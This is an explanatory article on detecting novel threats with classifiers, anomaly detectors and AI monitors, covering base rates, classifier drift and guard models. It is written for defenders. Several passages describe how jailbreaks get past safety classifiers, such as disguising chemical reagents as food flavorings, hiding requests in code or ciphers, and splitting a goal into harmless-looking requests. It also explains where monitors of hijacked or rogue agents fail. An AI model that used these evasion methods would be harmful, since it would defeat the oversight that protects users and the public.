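# Detecting novel threats with supervised classifiers, anomaly detectors and AI monitors

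## Novel threats, three kinds of monitor and the arithmetic of false alarms

Threat detection is the automatic screening of activity on a computer system for acts that the system's operator would want to stop or investigate. On a company network, this activity is log-ins, file copies and traffic between machines. On an AI service, it is people's conversations with a language model and the actions of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a mail client or a code editor on someone's behalf. Nobody can read all of this, so operators run monitors, which automatically score activity and raise alarms.

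A threat is an act or pattern of acts, by a person or an AI system, that the operator would want to stop or investigate. The definition depends on the operator because the same act isn't always a threat. For example, a company would want to investigate a stranger's scan of its servers, but not a routine scan by its own security team. A novel threat is one unlike any that the monitor's builders had examples or descriptions of.

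### Four cases of novelty

People who disagree about whether some method "catches unknown attacks" often have different unknowns in mind. Four cases are worth keeping apart.

A **variant** is a known kind of threat in a new form. The standard example from network security is the polymorphic virus, which rewrites its own code as it spreads but does the same damage each time. A scanner looking for the old sequence of bytes won't find it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant used against AI services. Attackers broke up a familiar kind of forbidden request, about dangerous substances, hid the pieces in the functions of innocent-looking software, and told the model to reassemble the question and answer it.

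A **new kind of threat** fits no category the operator has defined. For example, a network operator may have rules against theft and sabotage, but an intruder might use the servers to mine cryptocurrency without stealing or damaging anything. For AI agents, one such threat can be prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or an e-mail and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran several guard models, which are classifiers that judge conversations with another model, and note that these had no category for a prompt injection failure. Researchers had been writing about prompt injection since at least 2023, so a threat can be well known in the literature and still be new to a particular monitor.

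A **distributed pattern** is a threat visible only across many events, each of which looks harmless. For example, an attacker who tries one common password on each of ten thousand accounts leaves a single failed log-in per account, which looks like a typing mistake. Another example is what Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that would each pass a filter. The harmful tasks in their benchmark break into three to thirteen such requests, with a median of seven.

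**Harmless novelty** is unfamiliar activity that is not a threat. A new backup program that copies every file server at two in the morning looks much like data theft. When a company gives its AI agents a new tool, they make thousands of tool calls unlike any the monitor's builders saw. Nearly all activity is harmless, so nearly all unfamiliar activity is harmless too, which is the main reason novel threats are hard to detect.

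### Three questions

The monitors in use today differ in the question that their builders want answered about an event.

A supervised classifier is a model trained on examples labelled as threat or harmless, and it flags events that resemble known threats. It has a fair chance of catching variants that stay close to its training examples, but it may miss a new kind of threat that resembles none of them.

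An anomaly detector is a model of normal activity, built without threat labels, that checks whether an event differs from normal. Its main advantage is that it needs no description of the threat. However, it cannot distinguish the cryptocurrency miner from the backup program if both are equally unusual.

An AI monitor is a general language model instructed to read the conversations or actions of users or other AI systems and judge whether anything would look wrong to a reader who knows the rules. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt of this type, along with other monitors. The prompt gives a language model the user's task and a record of the agent's actions so far, then asks whether the agent's latest step serves some purpose other than the user's. The question isn't limited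 to particular attacks, so in principle it covers attacks that nobody has listed.

None of the three kinds of monitor can detect a pattern spread across many events if it checks each event separately. Someone first has to give the monitor a whole history or group events from many sources.

Detecting attacks by their resemblance to known ones and by their departure from normal activity are both old ideas. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) traces the field to a 1980 report in which James P. Anderson proposed searching system logs for abnormal hours, volumes or patterns of use. The research institute SRI began building such a system in 1983, using statistical profiles to catch misuse by insiders. It then added a rule-based expert system in its Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES) and combined rules and profiles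 in a successor called NIDES, according to *The Future of Misuse Detection*, a retrospective on the SRI projects in Communications of the ACM. SRI described NIDES as raising an alarm when a user's activity departed from that user's established habits or matched a rule for a known type of intrusion. Supervised classifiers now learn from examples the kind of patterns that people wrote into those rules by hand.

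### The error rates

An event is whatever the monitor scores: a log record, a message, a whole conversation. The score is a number that should be higher for threats than for harmless events, and the threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more threats and also produces more false alarms. Four quantities describe the result:

- **Recall** is the share of real threats that raise an alarm.
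- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real threats.
- The **base rate** is the share of all events that are threats.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm. It is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which can be thousands of times higher when threats are rare.

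Research papers often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or a base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but doesn't show what an operator's alarm queue will look like.

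Precision follows from the other three rates by Bayes' theorem. Write T for "the event is a threat" and A for "the event raises an alarm". Precision is the probability of T given A, and the theorem turns that around:

P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / P(A)

Here P(A | T) is recall and P(T) is the base rate. An alarm can come from a threat or from a harmless event, so its overall probability P(A) is the sum of the two routes: recall × base rate for threats, and false-positive rate × (1 − base rate) for harmless events. Hence

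precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Dividing true alarms by false ones gives a form that is easier to use in one's head:

true alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

If one event in 10,000 is a threat, recall has to be about 10,000 times the false-positive rate for half of the alarms to be real. Recall cannot exceed 1, so a monitor that already catches half of all threats can at most double its ratio of true to false alarms by catching the rest. Cutting the false-positive rate can improve that ratio a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

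### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is leaving the base rate out of this calculation. Axelsson introduces it with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher, and Axelsson admits that the result surprised him too.

He put numbers to the same calculation for computer intrusions. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs, ten records per intrusion. Twenty records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.00002.

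Suppose now that the detector has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The formula gives

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001 × 0.99998) ≈ 0.67

The installation produces 100,000 events a day, counting every ten records as one event. If the detector catches both intrusions and raises about one false alarm, two alarms in three are real. At a more believable recall of 70%, precision falls to about 58%. If the false-positive rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which still sounds excellent for most machine-learning tasks, the officer in charge gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is 2%. Axelsson expected an officer who got that many false alarms to stop checking them.

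When the detector raises no alarm, it is nearly always right, because 99.998% of records are harmless. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate on this network, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure here.

Axelsson's longer version of 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared the requirement with the few test results published at the time. The anomaly detectors he examined had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best of the signature-based systems, which match activity against descriptions of known attacks, came close to meeting the requirement in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. For several of the others, between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would have been real.

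The weak point of the argument is the base rate, which Axelsson chose by judgement and called subjective. With 200 intrusions a day instead of two, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would give the same 67%. An operator who counts every automated password guess as an intrusion can reach that range, though mostly with alarms that need no one's attention. Axelsson also treated all intrusions as one type, equally easy to detect, and he wrote that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could. The formula is not in dispute, but the numbers that go into it remain open in any given deployment.

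Security researchers have known this argument for 25 years but have not always applied it. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and listed the base-rate fallacy among ten common pitfalls. They found the fallacy fully present in only a tenth of the papers, but 77% of the authors who answered their survey agreed that it occurs often in the field. More than half of the papers used performance measures that were at least partly unsuited to the task. In their example, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate faces 100 harmless events for each threat, so it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 threats it detects.

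### A million conversations a day

If an AI service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are threats, the base rate is 0.0001. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of the threats and misses 10. The false-positive rate determines how many of the other 999,900 conversations also raise alarms.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
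| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.38% | 90 | about 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 40% | 0.05% | 40 | about 500 | 7% |

The two middle rates come from practice. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, report that an earlier generation of the company's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. Its successor, a cascade in which a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more, flagged 0.05%. Both figures are shares of all traffic, so they include any real threats the classifiers caught, but such threats are so rare that the false-positive rates must be nearly the same. On this service, reducing the rate from 0.38% to 0.05% removes about 3,300 false alarms a day, each of which would wrongly turn a user away if the classifier blocks answers outright.

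Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 85% of alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real threats at 90% recall, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless conversations.

The last row of the table covers novel threats. Suppose the hundred threats are of a kind the monitor handles badly, and recall falls to 40%. Precision halves, to about 7%, and the number of missed threats rises from 10 to 60. The operator would have trouble noticing, because the daily total of alarms drops only from about 590 to about 540, well within what an ordinary change in traffic could produce.

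### Test sets full of attacks

Published evaluations seldom resemble this service. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. In test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share. Researchers have a decent reason to include many attacks, since they need them to measure recall well. But precision measured on such a set is almost no guide to precision in use.

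*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how much precision depends on how common failures are, in the related task of detecting AI agents that fail at their job. Failures made up 144 of its 165 test runs, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. At a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 0.25 if one run in twenty failed and 0.06 if one in a hundred did.

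Abbasi and colleagues did the calculation for attacks. One of their own detectors, a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent used and how, had an AUROC of 0.879, which many researchers would present as a good result. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. The choice of harmless examples mattered as much as the attack rate. Precision was 0.117 with only ordinary harmless sessions and 0.039 with harmless sessions that were deliberately hard to tell from attacks. A precision figure should therefore be reported with the base rate and the kind of harmless activity used in the test.

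The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. *StepShield* (2026) reports a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate on agents that go rogue. It calculates a precision of 60% when 8.1% of runs are rogue, as in its test set, and calls that base rate realistic. At the base rate of the million-conversation service, only about one in 600 of the same judge's alarms would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) used a similar base rate, 8%, to evaluate models that try to predict unethical actions before they are carried out. No model met both of the limits it describes as lenient, which were to catch at least three quarters of the bad cases and to be right in at least 70% of alarms.

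A rate of 8% may be realistic for some risky deployments, but evidence from one large internal deployment suggests a much lower one. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from staff testing the system. An alert is not necessarily a threat, and the monitor may have missed some threats, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them for the true rate to approach 8%.

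All these rates also depend on what counts as one event. If the monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.05% per message rather than per conversation, and a conversation has twenty messages, about 1% of harmless conversations will contain a false alarm, assuming that errors are independent. That brings the service back to 10,000 false alarms a day. In practice errors cluster, which lowers the share of conversations affected a little. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on agents that sometimes leaked information. With a nominal false-positive rate of 5% per tool call, independent errors would have put at least one flag in about 69% of episodes, but the actual figure was 59%. The per-call rate describes the workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if each flag halts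 the agent, more than half of all episodes stop.

### Why recall on unknown threats has no direct measurement

To calculate recall, an operator needs to know how many threats there were, including those that raised no alarm. A labelled test set provides that number. In live traffic, nobody has counted the novel threats that went undetected, so the operator can't calculate recall for them.

Reviewers can estimate how many threats a monitor misses by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag, but when threats are rare, the sample has to be enormous. In the running example, a monitor with 90% recall misses ten threats among more than 999,000 unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. At 40% recall, they would expect to find about six in a sample of that size. The method also works only if reviewers recognise the threats they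 read. They may not recognise a new kind of threat, and they cannot recognise a pattern distributed across many conversations, because no single conversation looks wrong.

Operators can instead compare the alarms with incidents that were discovered some other way. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is good evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of incidents employees notice, but the comparison can't reveal incidents that both missed. The employees' reports and the monitor's alarms also aren't fully independent, because whatever makes an act conspicuous to a colleague probably makes it conspicuous to a language model.

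Simulated attacks are similarly limited to what testers can think of. Pramod and colleagues argue formally that the set of harmful intents is unknowable in advance, so any written specification of it is incomplete, and benchmark results probably overestimate real safety. Older evidence supports this argument. Axelsson notes that in the DARPA evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the systems' developers had not seen. Researchers can reproduce that drop with a held-out test, in which they deliberately leave some kinds of threat out of training. But such a test measures recall only on threats that someone already knew about, and how well the result carries over to threats no one has imagined is a matter of judgement.

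### Why last month's false-positive rate may not hold

False positives are much easier to measure. Almost all traffic is harmless, so an operator can run a new monitor silently for a month, count its alarms and get a good estimate. A precise estimate requires many sessions, though. One text-based detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, and they could conclude only that its false positive rate was below about 0.4%. For the million-conversation service, that could mean anywhere from zero to 4,000 false alarms a day.

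The larger difficulty is that the operator's estimate is based on one month's activity, and harmless activity changes. People find new uses for a service, the company ships a feature, or a new customer arrives with unusual habits. If a tenth of the conversations move to a new, innocent use on which the monitor's false-positive rate is 2%, while the rest stay at 0.05%, false alarms rise from 500 a day to about 2,450. Precision falls from 15% to 3.5%, although neither the monitor nor the number of threats has changed.

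Abbasi and colleagues measured this problem in a neural network that reads the sequence of an agent's tool calls. They set its threshold on training data, where all the tools were familiar, and its false-positive rate on test sessions was 4.5%. When they hid the tool names, so that every tool looked new to the detector, and left the sessions otherwise unchanged, the rate rose to 73.7%. Part of the cause was that the network had an input for "unknown tool" that was never used in training. When they also hid some tool names at random during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%. So builders can prepare a detector for a change they foresee. The same study found that thresholds also failed on new subject areas, even in a detector with no such untrained input.

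This is easy to miss in standard tests. Axelsson remarked that false alarms in the DARPA evaluation did not rise along with the unfamiliar attacks. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but kept the background traffic the same, so nothing in the test was both new and harmless.

An operator who sees the alarms multiply will usually raise the threshold until the alarm rate returns to normal. Abbasi and colleagues tried a version of this. They took 200 unlabelled sessions from a subject area that the detectors had not seen in training and reset the thresholds to restore the old alarm rate. For the neural network at a 2% attack rate, recall fell to between 12% and 27%, compared with 68% on subject areas seen in training. They could measure this loss because they had labels for their test sessions, which operators don't have for live traffic.

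## Supervised classifiers: learning from known threats

An operator with plenty of examples of the threats it wants to catch usually starts with a supervised classifier. The builders collect and label examples, train a model on them, choose a threshold, deploy the model and retrain it when it starts to miss threats. Each of these steps affects the score an unfamiliar threat gets.

### From labelled examples to alarms

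Android apps illustrate the labelling step well, because researchers have large archives of them that record each app's date. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many antivirus engines. They labelled an app harmless if no engine flagged it and malware if four or more did, and discarded the rest. This takes little work, but the labels come from other detectors, so malware that every engine missed goes into the training data labelled as harmless. Verdicts also change, and about 5% of the apps from 2017 that were labelled malware later had a harmless verdict. Human analysts may label more accurately, but they are slow. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand.

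The builders then turn each example into numbers. For each app, Haque and colleagues recorded the presence or absence of features such as requested permissions, calls to system functions and web addresses in the code. This gave 9.7 million possible features, of which they kept the 4,561 that varied enough between apps. The classifier cannot distinguish between apps that differ only in the discarded features.

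The simplest model to train on such numbers is logistic regression. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z, called the logit, can be any number, while p always lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for each threat and −log(1 − p) for each harmless example, so a confident mistake adds far more to the penalty than a hesitant one. The decision boundary is the set of points where z = 0 and p = 0.5. Neural networks and decision trees can form much more complicated boundaries, but they also learn them from labelled examples.

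The usual classifier for conversations is a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled conversations to answer each one with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. Because the original model has already learned from a vast amount of text which words have similar meanings, a guard model is more likely to recognise a threat phrased in a new way than a classifier that looks for particular words.

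A classifier's output depends on the share of threats in its training data, so it may not match the chance that an event is a threat, and 50% may not be the right threshold for an alarm. Pendlebury and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has only two inputs. As they raise the share of malware in training from 10% to 90%, its decision boundary moves towards the harmless apps, so the classifier catches more malware but also flags more harmless apps.

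Builders set the threshold separately from training, using harmless traffic. To get a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they can score 100,000 harmless conversations and put the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for this rate on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This procedure sets the false-positive rate but doesn't control recall, the share of threats the classifier catches. A threat unlike the training examples raises an alarm only if its score happens to exceed the threshold.

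### Scores in places without examples

Suppose a company whose only known threats are data thieves and password guessers trains a classifier on the accounts in its network. The inputs are the gigabytes an account copies out per hour (x₁) and its failed log-ins per minute (x₂), and training produces the logit z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4. Accounts in the training data copied between 0 and 3 gigabytes an hour. A thief who copies 3 gigabytes an hour and has no failed log-ins gets a logit of 2, or a 0.88 probability of being a threat, which seems reasonable.

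An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on the servers copies almost no data and doesn't mistype passwords. The classifier therefore gives this intruder a logit of −4 and a threat probability of 0.018, about the same as for the least active employee. A harmless new backup program that copies 10 gigabytes an hour gets a logit of 16 and a probability of 0.9999999.

Processor load would have revealed the miner, but the company didn't record it. Recording it would have made little difference, because none of the known threats differed from harmless accounts in processor load, so the classifier would not have learned to use it. The problem with the backup program is that the classifier has to extrapolate. The logit keeps growing with distance from the boundary, so the classifier can be most confident far from its training data, where there is the least evidence for its score. Decision trees instead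 extend the score of their outermost region indefinitely, but there is no more evidence for that score.

The score a classifier gives to an input unlike its training examples is arbitrary, in the sense that many different neural networks can fit the same examples equally well. These networks tend to give similar scores near the examples, because training penalizes errors there, but their scores can differ elsewhere. Which network the builders get depends on things like the random starting weights. A new kind of threat may still get a high score if it shares some feature with a known one, but the builders have no basis for counting on it.

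### Constitutional Classifiers++: examples generated from rules

If a classifier is reliable only near its examples, one remedy is to produce many more. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how synthetic training data is generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Anthropic's Claude models may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This lets the company cover many phrasings of a forbidden request before any attacker has used them.

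The first version, from 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give out forbidden information) from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7%. It used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, and testers found ways to exploit that separation. For example, they had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that the reply looked innocent on its own. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues gave a Claude model graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one disguise and to 49% under another.

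To fix this, they used an exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the prompt as the model produces it. This takes about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model must read every reply. They then used activation probes to reduce the amount of computing needed.

**The probe.** A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model needs anyway to choose the next word. The probe is a logistic regression on these numbers. If aₜ is the list of activations from all layers at token t, the probe's logit is

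zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Probes take very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

A single token can produce a high score by accident, so the classifier averages its logits over the last 16 tokens during training. In use, it switches to an exponential moving average, a running mean that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

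Training has a further difficulty, which is that the label belongs to the whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two conversations that begin with the same innocent paragraph, after which one turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would label every token of that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on 50% for both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token by

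weight at t = e^(z̄ₜ) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens in the exchange)

where z̄ is the averaged logit. A token with a logit of −3 then has about one four-hundredth of the weight of a token with a logit of +3. The probe can give the innocent paragraph a low score almost without penalty, provided that its score rises once the harmful part begins. In a harmless conversation, nearly all of the penalty falls on the highest scores. This suits a monitor that cuts off the reply at the first alarm.

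The best probe let roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts succeed, nearly matching a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The probe did worse without the smoothing or the weighting, or when it read fewer layers. It flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

**The combination.** In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits:

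z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier's firm score outweighs the probe's fairly suspicious one. The combination outperformed either alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two making different mistakes, since the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

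They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, earlier design = 100% | High-risk attacks found | Testers' queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

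The large drop in computing overhead is easy to believe. Anthropic says the final design adds about 1% to the computing the protected model uses.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the system ran silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It is usually compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the first version. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own copy of that first design, it had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps better training or a different threshold. A refusal rate is also not strictly a false-positive rate, although Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries.

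To get the robustness figures, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find a jailbreak that worked on eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found one high-risk attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions in that much detail. These counts are too small to rank the designs. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks that worked on every question against the third design in the table, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

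The rules and test questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the testers spent those hours looking for variants of a few listed harms. The results on those harms are good, but training on these rules does not teach the classifier to flag harms the rules leave out, such as helping a user stalk someone.

### Malware classifiers tested on later malware

Attackers and ordinary users both change their habits, so a classifier becomes less accurate over time even if nobody tries to defeat it. Researchers missed much of this decline for years because of how they tested. Pendlebury and colleagues retested published Android malware classifiers on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. When they shuffled the apps before dividing them into training and test sets, as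 most earlier studies had done, two of the classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Malware comes in families of related programs. Shuffling the samples before splitting them tends to put at least one member of each family into the training set, so the test consists mostly of variants of malware the classifier has already seen. Splitting by date also tests the classifier on families that appeared after the training data was collected. Recall fell most, averaging 0.48 and 0.20 over the two years, while precision averaged 0.75 and 0.77.

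Haque and colleagues repeated the exercise over a longer period. They trained LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed about 2% of malware from the same two years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. The false-positive rate stayed between 1% and 3% and fell slightly, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed that the classifier was missing more malware.

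The decline wasn't steady, though. Performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024, a year for which the dataset had only 794 malware samples. On another collection of apps, which ended in 2018, the share of missed malware rose from 22% to 48% after one year and then levelled off. How fast a classifier's performance declines seems to depend on what attackers do in a given year, so nobody can sensibly decide in advance how long to use it.

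An operator can set a classifier's uncertain verdicts aside for a person to check, but this catches mistakes on unfamiliar apps only when the classifier was uncertain about them. Pendlebury and colleagues tested setting uncertain verdicts aside with two classifiers. One improved from 0.58 to 0.72, with 10,283 of about 72,000 apps set aside. The other fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28, which suggests that it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. After they retrained it on a higher proportion of malware, setting apps aside did help, but it meant setting aside a third of all apps.

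The obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier, and the main effort is in labelling new apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the 1% of each month's apps that the first classifier was least sure about, its score rose from 0.58 to 0.71. That took 709 labels over two years, or about nine days' work at 80 a day. Labelling all 71,988 apps, which would take 900 days, and retraining monthly raised the score to 0.82, still below the 0.91 of the shuffled test. Labelling a quarter of the apps worked just as well. Choosing apps by the classifier's uncertainty also means that analysts will never see new malware that it confidently scores as harmless.

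*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the same study, also reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. *MARD* (2026) tested CL-Malware, a classifier updated by selective labelling of this kind. Its F1 held at about 90% on apps from 2017 to 2019 but fell to 71% on apps from 2021. *Moirae* (2026) reports an accuracy of 61.5% for the same system in 2021. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the two papers' results differ and each paper proposes a rival detector, which would look better against a weak baseline.

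### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Guard models are newer, and there is less evidence on how well they handle unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he wrote for the study. The model with the best overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

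These figures overstate the problem for some models. Accuracy counts correct verdicts on harmless prompts too, and about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard model that approved everything would drop from 38% to 7% without having become any worse at spotting harm. Recall on each set can be estimated from Young's totals, on the assumption that a model did equally well on harmless prompts in both:

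| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The two strong models lost most of their recall, while LlamaGuard-3-8B's recall was already low. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young says generalises best, caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, but it also wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

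It isn't clear what caused the drop. The public prompts may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated the scores on them, and Young acknowledges that his data can't separate this from a difference in style. The new prompts mostly wrap a request in a professional pretext. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. An honest employee might ask some of these questions, so a guard model that lets them pass is arguably not mistaken. Young also wrote prompts in styles he expected to succeed. The result is decent evidence that a model can score well on a benchmark and still be weak on variants, but it's a poor estimate of how often real attacks would get through, and it doesn't test new kinds of threat.

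Young also found a failure that older classifiers can't have. In 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, two of the guard models answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Some of those answers contained the material that the guard was meant to block.

### Retraining from a single example

Supporters of supervised classifiers can concede most of this and reply that a monitor needn't recognise every attack in advance if its builders can repair it quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a monitor can be repaired. They took six jailbreak strategies and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned a guard model on these imitations and ordinary conversations, and set its threshold so that it refused no more often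 than before.

The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies then fell by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of the strategies that the guard had not seen. For example, one strategy hides the request in a code. The training examples used a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or numeric character codes, and the test used Morse code. Success on these variants fell by a factor of more than 15. Most of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, the average success rate over both tests was 12%, and with all 1,000 it was about 1.3%. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on the original strategies but generalised worse to the variants.

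So one example can greatly improve detection of other attacks that use the same strategy. The defender had an example of every strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that a guard trained on five would catch the sixth. The harmful requests also came from one standard collection, so only the way they were disguised was new.

Speed also depends on someone noticing the first case. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can identify successful jailbreaks after the fact, and suggest rewarding people who report them. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 100 harmful replies a day, and the operator takes ten days to notice it and one day to retrain the classifier. The jailbreak would produce about 1,100 harmful replies in that time. Cutting the retraining to an hour would prevent fewer than 100 of them, while noticing the jailbreak after two days would prevent 800. Peng and colleagues add that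 the approach may be inadequate where a single reply can cause great harm, since the harm would occur before the classifier was retrained.

### Which kinds of novelty a classifier can handle

Supervised classifiers are useful mainly for detecting variants of known threats. Builders can improve the odds of detection by generating imitations to train on or by retraining after the first incident. Whether a classifier detects a new kind of threat is mostly luck until someone supplies an example to train it on.

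Builders could train a classifier on whole account histories to catch distributed patterns. However, they would need labelled histories of earlier campaigns, and a campaign organised in a new way would again be unlike those examples.

Most harmless new activity doesn't set off a supervised classifier, because it doesn't resemble known threats in the features the classifier uses. This fits the low false-positive rate that Haque and colleagues found on apps up to a decade newer than the training data. The exceptions are harmless activities that do resemble a known threat, such as a chemistry student's questions or a backup program that copies far more data than any thief in the training set.

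## Anomaly detectors: flagging departures from normal

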